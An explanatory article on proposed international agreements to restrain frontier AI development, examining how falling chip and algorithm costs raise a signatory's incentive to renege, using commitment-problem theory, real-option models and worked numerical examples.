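# Falling costs of frontier AI and the incentive to break agreements on restraint

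## What a state gives up, and why its price changes

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. Some researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would stop developing it, or keep its development below a fixed limit, until they know how to build more powerful systems safely. The proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as those caused by AI that escapes human control or by weapons that AI helps design. Some also include compensation from other states, since a state that stays away from frontier AI may forgo wealth and military strength.

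A state that agrees not to develop frontier AI gives up the option to develop it later, and that option becomes cheaper to exercise as chips and training methods improve. Compensation that satisfied a government when it signed may look small a few years later. The government may then be tempted to break the agreement by developing the technology, openly or in secret. Researchers disagree about how much falling costs add to that temptation and what form of agreement could withstand it.

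### What an agreement would ask

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for as long as the dangers remain, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model. Engineers count this training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

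The draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and further training of existing models would have to stop at 10^23. An H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed one chip would take about 32 years to reach the cap, but a thousand chips would take only twelve days, so the draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the cap at full speed, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Some openly available models of 2025 had already been trained with four or five times as much compute as the cap allows, so a signatory would have to retreat from that year's frontier as well as promise not to advance it.

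Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a cap on computation, because developers would find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and allow only approved methods in the larger permitted training runs. A signatory could still use existing models, train small ones and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

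It would also keep most of what it needs to start again, including its engineers and chips, and would only be promising not to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens the time a defector would need; if the parties decommissioned their chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild. The state could probably also withdraw legally. Finke recommends a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, and assumes that the parties could not switch off one another's data centres. In that case, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

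### What it might receive

As founders of a coalition, the United States and China would each gain the other's restraint, but other states might want more. An early idea, raised in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), was that an international body would develop or acquire safe AI and give access to states that joined a regime of stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three kinds of benefit: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them. They argue that if the promise to share benefits is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a risky race.

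Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, adds security to the list: protection in a conflict, help against terrorism, and defences against missiles or biological weapons. Justen doubts that such benefits would be enough to make a government abandon its own advanced AI programme. If they were not, the United States might have to share power, for example by handing over copies of its best models or granting a veto over how it develops and uses them. Rewards can also be combined with exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, describes a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so states outside the scheme would lose markets.

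For the problem of falling costs, the timing of the benefit matters more than its kind. A state receives one-off compensation at or near signing, and nobody can take it back. Recurring compensation arrives period by period and stops if the state breaks the agreement. Most benefits can take either form.

| Benefit | One-off form | Recurring form |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | A copy of the model | Use of a model that stays on the provider's computers |
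| Computing capacity | Delivery of chips | Rented time in a foreign data centre |
| Money | A lump sum | A yearly share of AI profits |
| Security | Transfer of defensive technology | A standing guarantee of protection |

According to Justen, the United States would find it hard to revoke a financial benefit but could at any time cut off access through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model they do not hold themselves. This gives the provider leverage over the recipient and exposes the recipient to the provider's bad faith. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could renege on their commitments, leaving a country that had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before. Recipients therefore need to trust the provider more when benefits can be revoked.

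Justen mentions two ways to ease the difficulty. The parties could deposit something valuable with a neutral third party and forfeit it if they defect, an idea Justen calls speculative. They could also proceed in small reversible steps. China, for example, would halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But China could then also restart for reasons of its own.

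As of early December 2026, no state has signed a bargain of this kind. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist, and the United States and China have since agreed only on narrower matters. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that a September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. After the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and in the same week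 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Neither understanding limits AI development, and the chip controls deny China technology rather than compensating it for holding back.

### How the cost of a fixed capability falls

The computing cost of a training run is the number of operations it takes multiplied by the price of each operation. Both have been falling.

The price per operation falls as hardware price-performance (the computation a dollar of chips buys) rises. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz estimate that the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

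The number of operations falls as algorithmic efficiency rises. Efficiency here means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability, such as the best score of a given year, with the methods and data of the day. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, better data may account for most of the gain, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, though the Epoch essay gives a plausible range of two to fifty.

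Because the cost is the product of the two quantities, the yearly gains multiply. If chips deliver *h* times more computation per dollar each year, and a fixed capability needs *a* times less computation, then

cost after *t* years = starting cost ÷ (*h* × *a*)^*t*

Take a training run that costs $1 billion today, with *h* = 1.4 and *a* = 3. The cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Price per operation | Cost of the run |
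|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $1 billion |
| 1 | 33% | 71% | $238 million |
| 2 | 11% | 51% | $57 million |
| 3 | 3.7% | 36% | $13.5 million |

Most of the fall comes from algorithms. After three years, the run would still cost $364 million with better chips alone, but $37 million with better algorithms alone. At the combined rate, the cost halves in just under six months and reaches $1 million shortly before the fifth anniversary. A similar rate has occurred in practice on a small scale. Heim and Pilz report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold each year.

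The calculation covers only computation. A state would also have to pay engineers, gather data and cover the cost of failed experiments. It would need to obtain the newer chips and learn the newer methods, and an agreement might prevent both.

### The moving frontier, and models that others have trained

The run that costs $13.5 million in the third year reproduces a model that is by then three years old. Heim and Pilz separate two effects of this technical progress. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, which helps a follower, meaning a state or company trying to reach the frontier. The "performance effect" is that a given investment buys more performance each year, which helps whoever is already spending the most. A developer that still had $1 billion to spend in the third year of the example could do the equivalent of 74 of the original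 runs. So the cost of a fixed capability can fall steeply without narrowing the gap between leader and follower. The older model's value to a government depends on its intended use. Help in designing a pathogen stays dangerous however far the frontier has moved, but a military advantage over a rival depends on what the rival has.

A state can also use a model without training one. It can rent access through an API. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it; Heim and Pilz note that such a release is irreversible and removes the barrier of training costs. A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This still requires some training, but far less than the original developer needed. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an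 early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its "teacher" with about 3% of the training compute.

Training a model requires a large outlay before its first use, while the cost of running it, called the inference cost, grows with every request. A government could therefore acquire a model cheaply and still lack the chips to use it on a large scale.

These routes change how much a signatory gives up. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows existing models to stay in use but prohibits large new training runs and the research behind them. A state that can rent or download a good model loses only the difference between that model and the one it could have trained, and its independence from the supplier. A state without such access loses much more, and has more to gain from reneging as training costs fall.

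There are three competing views of how falling costs affect an agreement on restraint. The first is that they undo any bargain that rests on one-off compensation. The second is that they matter little, because the frontier keeps moving while old capabilities get cheaper. The third is that recurring compensation can sustain a bargain. Which view is right depends on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, how quickly followers catch up, whether costs would keep falling under an agreement, and how long an agreement can last while computing capacity grows.

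## The view that falling costs undo a one-off bargain

Once a state has received one-off compensation, the payer has nothing left to withhold, while the state's gain from breaking the agreement keeps growing. The argument draws on two bodies of theory that predate the debate about AI, one about states that fight wars both sides would rather avoid and the other about when firms make investments they cannot undo.

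### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states that fight could in principle have found a settlement that left both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to find one even when they calculate well. One reason is that they hide their strength and intentions from each other. Another is the commitment problem. Even two states that know each other's power and aims perfectly may be unable to rely on a settlement they have agreed to, because one of them will later have an incentive to break it and no higher authority can stop it.

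The commitment problem arises most clearly when power is shifting. In Fearon's model, state A proposes a division of whatever is in dispute in each period, and state B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is modest in the first period and higher in every later one. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will concede without fighting. A may want to promise moderation in advance, but B knows that nothing will bind A to the promise. The most A can do is let B have everything in the first period. If the coming shift is large enough, that one good period does not make up for the worse ones that follow, and B does better to attack while it still has the advantage. B attacks to avoid the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, and may do so even if it does not fear a future attack by A.

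Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russian leaders might have wished to promise never to press hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, but such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy that Austria would have had to accept, so it would have been tempted to do so whatever its original intentions. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it produced the war on its own.

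Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics, and gave a general condition for it. Two parties divide a stream of benefits with a total value of *B*. Each could use force, or some other wasteful kind of power, to secure a certain amount for itself: *M*₁ for the rising party and *M*₂ for the other. Bargaining breaks down if

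δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

where δ, a number slightly below one, is the weight the parties give to the next period. The left side measures how much the rising party's position improves in a single period. The right side is the surplus that the parties save by not using force. A slow shift can therefore be harmless even if it is large in the end, since the parties can adjust the terms as they go. For two patient states deciding whether to fight, the condition becomes simple: if war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of victory is about to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

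In an agreement on AI, the signatory is the rising party, and it cannot bind the government that will be in office once development becomes affordable. The payer can foresee this, and a government that expects a promise to fail has little reason to pay for it. It may prefer to race ahead, or to use force while it can. The commitment problem can therefore prevent agreements from being signed, as well as undermine existing ones. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory in this way and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops artificial superintelligence.

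Some kinds of compensation would make matters worse. Fearon describes disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Compensating a party for restraint with a shipment of chips or a copy of an advanced model creates a similar problem, because it lowers the recipient's cost of developing frontier AI.

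The same reasoning suggests a partial remedy. According to Fearon, a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. Similarly, a signatory that exported or dismantled its chips would make its promise more believable by making it harder to break.

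### An option whose exercise price falls

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price, called the exercise price. Economists call the same kind of right over a physical investment a "real option". A state's ability to develop frontier AI fits the definition, with the cost of development as the exercise price.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the theory with a factory that would make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The factory costs $800 and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds today, its expected revenue has a present value of $1,100, which is $300 more than the factory costs. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain has a present value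 of $386. The firm should wait, even though building today would be profitable.

Pindyck then varies the cost of the factory. As long as it exceeds $642,

value of the option = 750 − 0.455 × cost

At a cost of $1,200, the firm would lose $100 by building today, yet the right to build is worth $204. Each $100 reduction in the cost adds about $45 to that value. If the cost is below $642, the firm should build immediately, because it would lose more revenue by waiting than it could save by avoiding a mistake. Likewise, a state that renounces frontier AI can give up something valuable even if developing it now would waste money, and what it gave up becomes more valuable as the cost falls.

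But an option's value comes partly from the freedom to exercise it later, which complicates the case against one-off bargains. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) analysed projects whose benefits and costs both change at random over time. They found that the usual rule of investing as soon as benefits exceed costs can be badly wrong. If a project's value has no tendency to rise or fall, and the variance of its yearly changes and the interest rate are both 2%, the investor should wait until the benefits are double the cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of investment on the same two features, the irreversibility of most investments and the uncertainty of their future returns.

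When costs are sure to fall, waiting can be worthwhile even without uncertainty. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* shows that if the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take more than about 26 months on today's machine will finish sooner if its owner waits and then buys a faster one. Falling costs therefore make the option a state has renounced more valuable, but they also give the state a reason to wait before using it.

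### A worked example

A simple model combines the two effects. Its numbers are invented and come from no published study. Suppose that a fixed capability would be worth *V* = 100 to a state, in billions of dollars, and that reneging would bring penalties worth *S* = 20 in sanctions and lost reputation. On the day of signing, development would cost *C* = 200. The cost then falls by a factor of three each year, somewhat more slowly than the factor of 4.2 in the earlier calculation for chips and algorithms together. In continuous form,

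*C*(*t*) = 200 × e^(−*ct*), with *c* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The government discounts future gains at *r* = 5% a year. It has no rival for the moment.

If the state reneges at time *t*, it gains *V* − *S* − *C*(*t*), or 80 − *C*(*t*). On the day of signing it would lose 120. The development cost drops to 80 after ten months, after which reneging is profitable.

The state would still do better to wait. A short delay postpones the gain, which costs the state interest at a rate of *r*(*V* − *S* − *C*) a year. The delay also makes development cheaper, which saves *cC* a year. At month ten the gain is zero, so the delay costs nothing, while the development cost is falling at a rate of about 88 a year. Waiting stops paying when the two amounts are equal:

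*r*(*V* − *S* − *C*) = *cC*

*C* = *r*(*V* − *S*) ÷ (*r* + *c*) = 4 ÷ 1.149 ≈ 3.5

The cost reaches this level about 3.7 years after signing. McDonald and Siegel's formula for a changing investment cost gives the same result once the randomness is removed. The state waits until the benefits are 23 times the cost, compared with twice the cost for the investor in their example, because the cost is falling so quickly.

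The state gains about 76.5 by breaking the agreement in year 3.7. Discounted to the day of signing, that gain is worth 63.6, which is the value of the option the state gives up.

| Years after signing | Development cost | Gain from reneging at once | Value of the option | Annual payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −120 | 63.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 66.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 57.8 | 70.3 | 0 |
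| 3 | 7.4 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 0 |
| 3.7 | 3.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | less than 0.01 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |

A lump sum of 63.6 at signing would be a fair price. If the state invested it at 5%, it would have 76.5 by year 3.7, which equals what it could then gain by reneging. But it could keep the 76.5 and renege as well. Since the state has the money whether or not it complies, the money does not affect its decision, and doubling the lump sum would not change that.

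A payer could make two errors in this example. The first is to look only at the day of signing, when development would lose the state 120, and so offer nothing for the option. A good forecast of costs would correct this pricing mistake. The second is to expect a payment to bind the recipient after the recipient has banked it, which no forecast can correct.

A lump sum can fail even if costs never fall. If development cost 50 and stayed there, the state would gain 30 by reneging the day after it signed. If the cost stayed at 200, the state would never want to renege. When the cost falls from 200 towards zero, the state is tempted to renege only after the payer has handed over the money, and the agreement may look sound until then.

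### The payment that would keep the state compliant

Recurring compensation works differently in the model. To keep the state compliant for a little longer, a payment has to cover what the state loses by waiting, which is the interest on its postponed gain minus the saving from cheaper development:

annual payment = *r*(*V* − *S* − *C*) − *cC* = *r*(*V* − *S*) − (*r* + *c*)*C*(*t*)

The required payment is negative before year 3.7, when the state prefers to wait anyway and the payer doesn't need to offer anything. It then rises quickly, to 1.2 a year by year 4 and 3.1 by year 5, and levels off just below 4, which is 5% of 80.

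To compare this stream with the lump sum, discount each payment back to the day of signing and add them up from *T* = 3.7 onwards. The first term, *r*(*V* − *S*), adds up to 80e^(−*rT*), and the second to *C*(*T*)e^(−*rT*). The difference is

e^(−*rT*) × [80 − *C*(*T*)] = 0.832 × 76.5 = 63.6

The two forms of compensation cost the payer the same. Under the annual form, however, a state that reneged would forfeit its remaining payments, which are always worth at least as much as it could gain by reneging. After year 3.7 the remaining payments equal the gain, so a prudent payer would add a margin. The state would have to trust the payer to keep paying for decades.

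A state that had already received the lump sum could also threaten to renege and demand the annual payments as well. The bargain would formally remain in force, but the payer would have paid twice for the same restraint, 127 in all. Fearon's rising state behaves in much the same way. It grows stronger, asks for more and gets it without a war. Theorists of nuclear proliferation call an arrangement that concedes such benefits in advance a butter-for-bombs agreement.

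### What a rival changes

Between month ten and year 3.7, a span of nearly three years, the state could profit from reneging but prefers to wait. It prefers to wait only because nobody else can take the prize. Pindyck notes that a firm loses the chance to wait if it expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm.

Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, surveys models of this kind of race. In the basic version, two firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns more, and the other earns less until it adopts too. If both firms must commit to a date in advance, one adopts early and the other late, and the early one does better. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, examine what happens if the firms can instead observe and respond to each other. If one firm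 plans to adopt on the best date for a leader, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives its competitor a reason to go earlier still. The date moves forward until going first is no more profitable than going second, and the firms lose the gain from waiting.

The same reasoning changes the result of the worked example if two signatories hold the same option and only the first to exercise it obtains the 100. Each would want to renege just before the other, which would bring the date forward to month ten, when going first gains nothing. The option was worth 63.6 to a state that held it alone, but in the race it is worth nothing to either, though both still have to compete. If losing the race would also do a state harm worth 30, for example by leaving it militarily inferior, it would rather renege at a loss of up to 30 than let the other go first. The race would then be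 decided when the cost reached 110, about six and a half months after signing and before development was profitable. Annual payments that began in year 3.7 would come much too late.

Even firms do not always race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that two firms can both wait and adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. They also found that their two-firm result does not extend to larger numbers of firms. According to Hoppe, a firm that is unsure whether a technology works may prefer to let another firm try it first and learn from the result. Uncertainty about a competitor's abilities also slows the race.

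The evidence that Hoppe reviews is mixed. Among American newspapers that could switch to offset printing in the 1960s, those whose only local competitor had closed were less likely to adopt the new presses, as one would expect if competition speeds up adoption. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the order of adoption mattered. In a study of 50 product markets, almost half of the pioneers failed, and late entrants did better on average. A state that could cheaply copy a rival's methods would have a similar reason to hold back, unless it thought the first mover would gain a decisive military advantage.

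### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The speed at which costs fall affects the date of the breach much more than the value of the option.

| Yearly fall in development cost | Reneging becomes profitable after | Best date to renege, without a rival | Value of the option at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 0 |
| By a factor of 1.4 | 2.7 years | 8.8 years | 44.9 |
| By a factor of 3 | 10 months | 3.7 years | 63.6 |
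| By a factor of 4.2 | 8 months | 3.0 years | 66.5 |

Better chips alone would achieve a factor of roughly 1.4. An agreement that stopped progress in algorithms but not in chips would therefore gain about five years, after which the lump sum would still not keep the state from reneging. The timing and the payment also depend on how patient the state is. At a discount rate of 10%, it reneges after 3.1 years, and the annual payment needed to restrain it approaches 8 instead of 4.

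The model also holds *V* constant. McDonald and Siegel consider projects that may suddenly become worthless, and show that this risk works like a higher discount rate. If there were a 10% chance each year that another invention would make the capability worthless before the state developed it, the option would be worth only 46.5 at signing, but the state would exercise it sooner, after 2.8 years. If *V* could instead rise or fall unpredictably, the option would be more valuable and the state would wait longer, because a government can choose not to develop a capability that turns out to be worth too little. If advances at the frontier made *V* fall steadily and quickly enough, the state would never gain from reneging.

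Because the development cost eventually becomes negligible, the state's long-run decision depends only on whether *V* exceeds *S*. Only penalties of 100 or more would deter it for good. Tripling the penalties from 20 to 60 halves the value of the option, to 30.8, but delays the breach by less than eight months. Secrecy weakens penalties further, since a penalty of 20 becomes an expected penalty of only 10 if the state has an even chance of escaping detection.

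Penalties could also stop working once the state had the capability. Fearon compares states with an overwhelming first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot sustain peace between them, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because the victim could not retaliate. If frontier AI gave a state that kind of advantage, neither sanctions nor the loss of annual payments would deter it.

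The assumption that nobody can take the lump sum back matters most. If the payer could recover the original 63.6 after a breach, reneging would become profitable in year 2.3 rather than month ten, and the state would wait until year 5.1 to do it. If the payer could recover the sum with 5% interest, the state would never come out ahead, because it would always have to return at least as much as it gained. But it is hard to collect money from a sovereign state that has spent it. The parties could avoid this problem by having a third party hold a deposit, as Justen suggests. A deposit of 80 that paid the state its interest of 4 a year would keep it in the agreement. But the state would then be receiving recurring compensation, with the payer's money set aside in advance.

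Finally, in the model, the state has no reason of its own to comply. In practice, a reputation for keeping agreements may be worth far more than 20 to a government that relies on many other treaties. A state may also value the restraint itself. If a government believed that developing the capability would expose its own country to expected harm of 80 or more, it would abstain without payment, however far the cost fell. The case against one-off compensation is therefore strongest for states that sign because of the compensation. It also applies to a state that signs out of fear, if a government less worried about the danger takes office after the money has been spent.

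## The view that the frontier moves away as old capability gets cheap

The worked example held the value of the renounced capability at 100 while its cost fell towards zero, which assumes that other developers make no further progress. If they keep advancing, a state that reneges in year four acquires what its rivals had four years earlier and may gain little from it. On this view, falling costs do limited damage to an agreement, because by the time a capability is cheap enough to tempt a government, it has lost much of its value.

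### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the link between money and performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, turns an investment of *i* dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, turns those operations into a model with performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

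An improvement in either step makes a given performance cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget more productive (the performance effect).

The paper follows three kinds of developer: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups. Suppose a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can reach it. Better chips and algorithms then take the large investor past the threshold, later the company, and finally the individual. By that time the large investor is far beyond X, so access has spread but their order by capability has not changed.

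Large investors will therefore usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities too, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities or helping to design a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues see this as an opportunity for the leader to test for a dangerous capability, warn governments and use its stronger models to build defences before the capability spreads. Specialised models may be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed and far below the 10^22 at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

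The leader's advantage also depends on how much performance can still improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. When performance is close to its maximum, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. In zero-sum competition, though, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal. For example, a trading firm whose software is slightly faster than its competitors' can take most of the profit.

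Pilz and colleagues expect a pause, in which leading developers stop when their models become too dangerous, to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. During a long pause, the access effect would gradually bring that capability within reach of others as costs fall.

### When developers do not share the gains equally

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. They then relax this assumption. Large investors can hire the best researchers, who often discover new methods first, and these investors increasingly keep the methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which their own teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can. Followers then get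 new methods through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Their costs fall more slowly, and the leader's advantage grows.

This secrecy has persisted. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

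Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private methods matter. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate the contribution of training compute from progress shared by the whole field, each developer's efficiency and each model's peculiarities.

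At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the best model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed only a factor of 7.5. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50, and private methods contributed about as much as shared ones, so a follower limited to shared methods would have seen a much smaller reduction. But private methods may not give a dependable advantage, since the same company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40.

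A signatory that had never been near the frontier would therefore find it more expensive to break the agreement than the general fall in costs suggests. A former leader, however, would still have its own methods and the people who developed them.

### Spending at the frontier keeps rising

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Training a frontier model, however, became more expensive. According to figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, about twenty times the cost of GPT-3.

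Spending has since grown much more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's research, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the cost of training a frontier model. An older Epoch AI series that covers only training shows spending on large models growing 2.4-fold a year.

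The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes the rise in spending on computation, despite its falling price, to the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource after it becomes cheaper that they spend more on it in total. An essay from Epoch AI, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model, reaches a similar conclusion but questions the analogy, because greater efficiency usually reduces consumption in modern energy markets. The effect on spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things that people buy. If it replaces them easily, a fall in its price will shift a larger share of spending towards it.

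The essay gives two reasons to expect this. More efficient algorithms make a very large training run more rewarding, and cheaper AI services can take over work that people now do. Wages make up about 60% of American output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on computation could grow a great deal if AI can do most jobs. The argument would fail if AI stopped acquiring new uses. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of output by 2000, but that share then fell, perhaps because most customers already had what they needed.

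Developers on limited budgets also benefit from a moving frontier. METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. From 2024 onwards, that length doubled about every three months. The pace was almost the same when counting only successes that cost no more than 1/32 of what a human would be paid for the task. This comparison covers inference cost, not training cost, and it allows more spending on longer tasks. Still, it is evidence that progress in capability has not depended on ever more expensive use.

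The growth in spending may not last. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI tripled its annualised revenue to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Investors have so far supplied the rest of the money. But according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their capacity to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. If compute grew more slowly, better chips and algorithms would still advance the frontier, but it would move away from followers more slowly.

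### When the capability loses value as it gets cheaper

The option model can represent a moving frontier if *V*, the value of the fixed capability, also falls. Suppose *V* starts at 100 and halves each year, while the development cost still starts at 200 and falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years after signing | Value | Development cost | Gain from reneging, no penalties | Gain from reneging, penalties of 20 |
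|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | −100 | −120 |
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | −16.7 | −36.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.2 | 2.8 | −17.2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 5.1 | −14.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 | −16.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | −17.7 |

With penalties of 20, the state never gains by reneging. Even at the best moment, shortly before year three, it would lose almost 15. Without penalties, it would gain from about month 20, but the gain peaks at just over 5 around year three and then shrinks. The option to renege without penalties is worth about 4.5 at signing, compared with 80 if the prize had kept its value of 100. A penalty of 6 would deter the state permanently, but deterring a state whose prize keeps its value would take a penalty of 100.

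The result depends on whether cost or value falls faster. Here the ratio of value to cost rises by half each year, so value eventually exceeds cost. If value fell by more than a factor of three each year, it would never exceed cost. If a state could buy better chips but not learn better algorithms, its costs would fall by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, more slowly than the value, and reneging would not be worthwhile even without penalties.

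Reneging becomes tempting again if the value declines more slowly. If the value took two years to halve, a state facing penalties of 20 could gain up to 9 by reneging between about month 17 and the middle of year five. The break-even halving time in this example is about 19 months.

Old capability also loses value in this way only if someone keeps advancing the frontier. That is plausible if a smaller state stays out of the race in return for benefits while the United States or China continues. But the draft by Scher and colleagues would stop the leaders too. If everyone complied, the renounced capability would still be the best in the world years later, so its value would not fall for this reason. A state that broke such an agreement could even overtake the old frontier. At the rate in the example, the original budget of 200 would buy the equivalent of 27 of the original training runs after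 three years, and the performance effect would then favour the defector.

### Advantages that depend on rank

Some of a capability's value comes from being ahead of rivals, as with a military lead or the premium customers pay for the best model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call such rewards positional. Their extreme example is a government contract that goes entirely to the best-performing model, however narrow its lead.

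The AI market roughly indicates how much rank is worth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best models with downloadable weights about four months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Yet according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Rank probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a company that gives its model away loses some revenue however good the model is.

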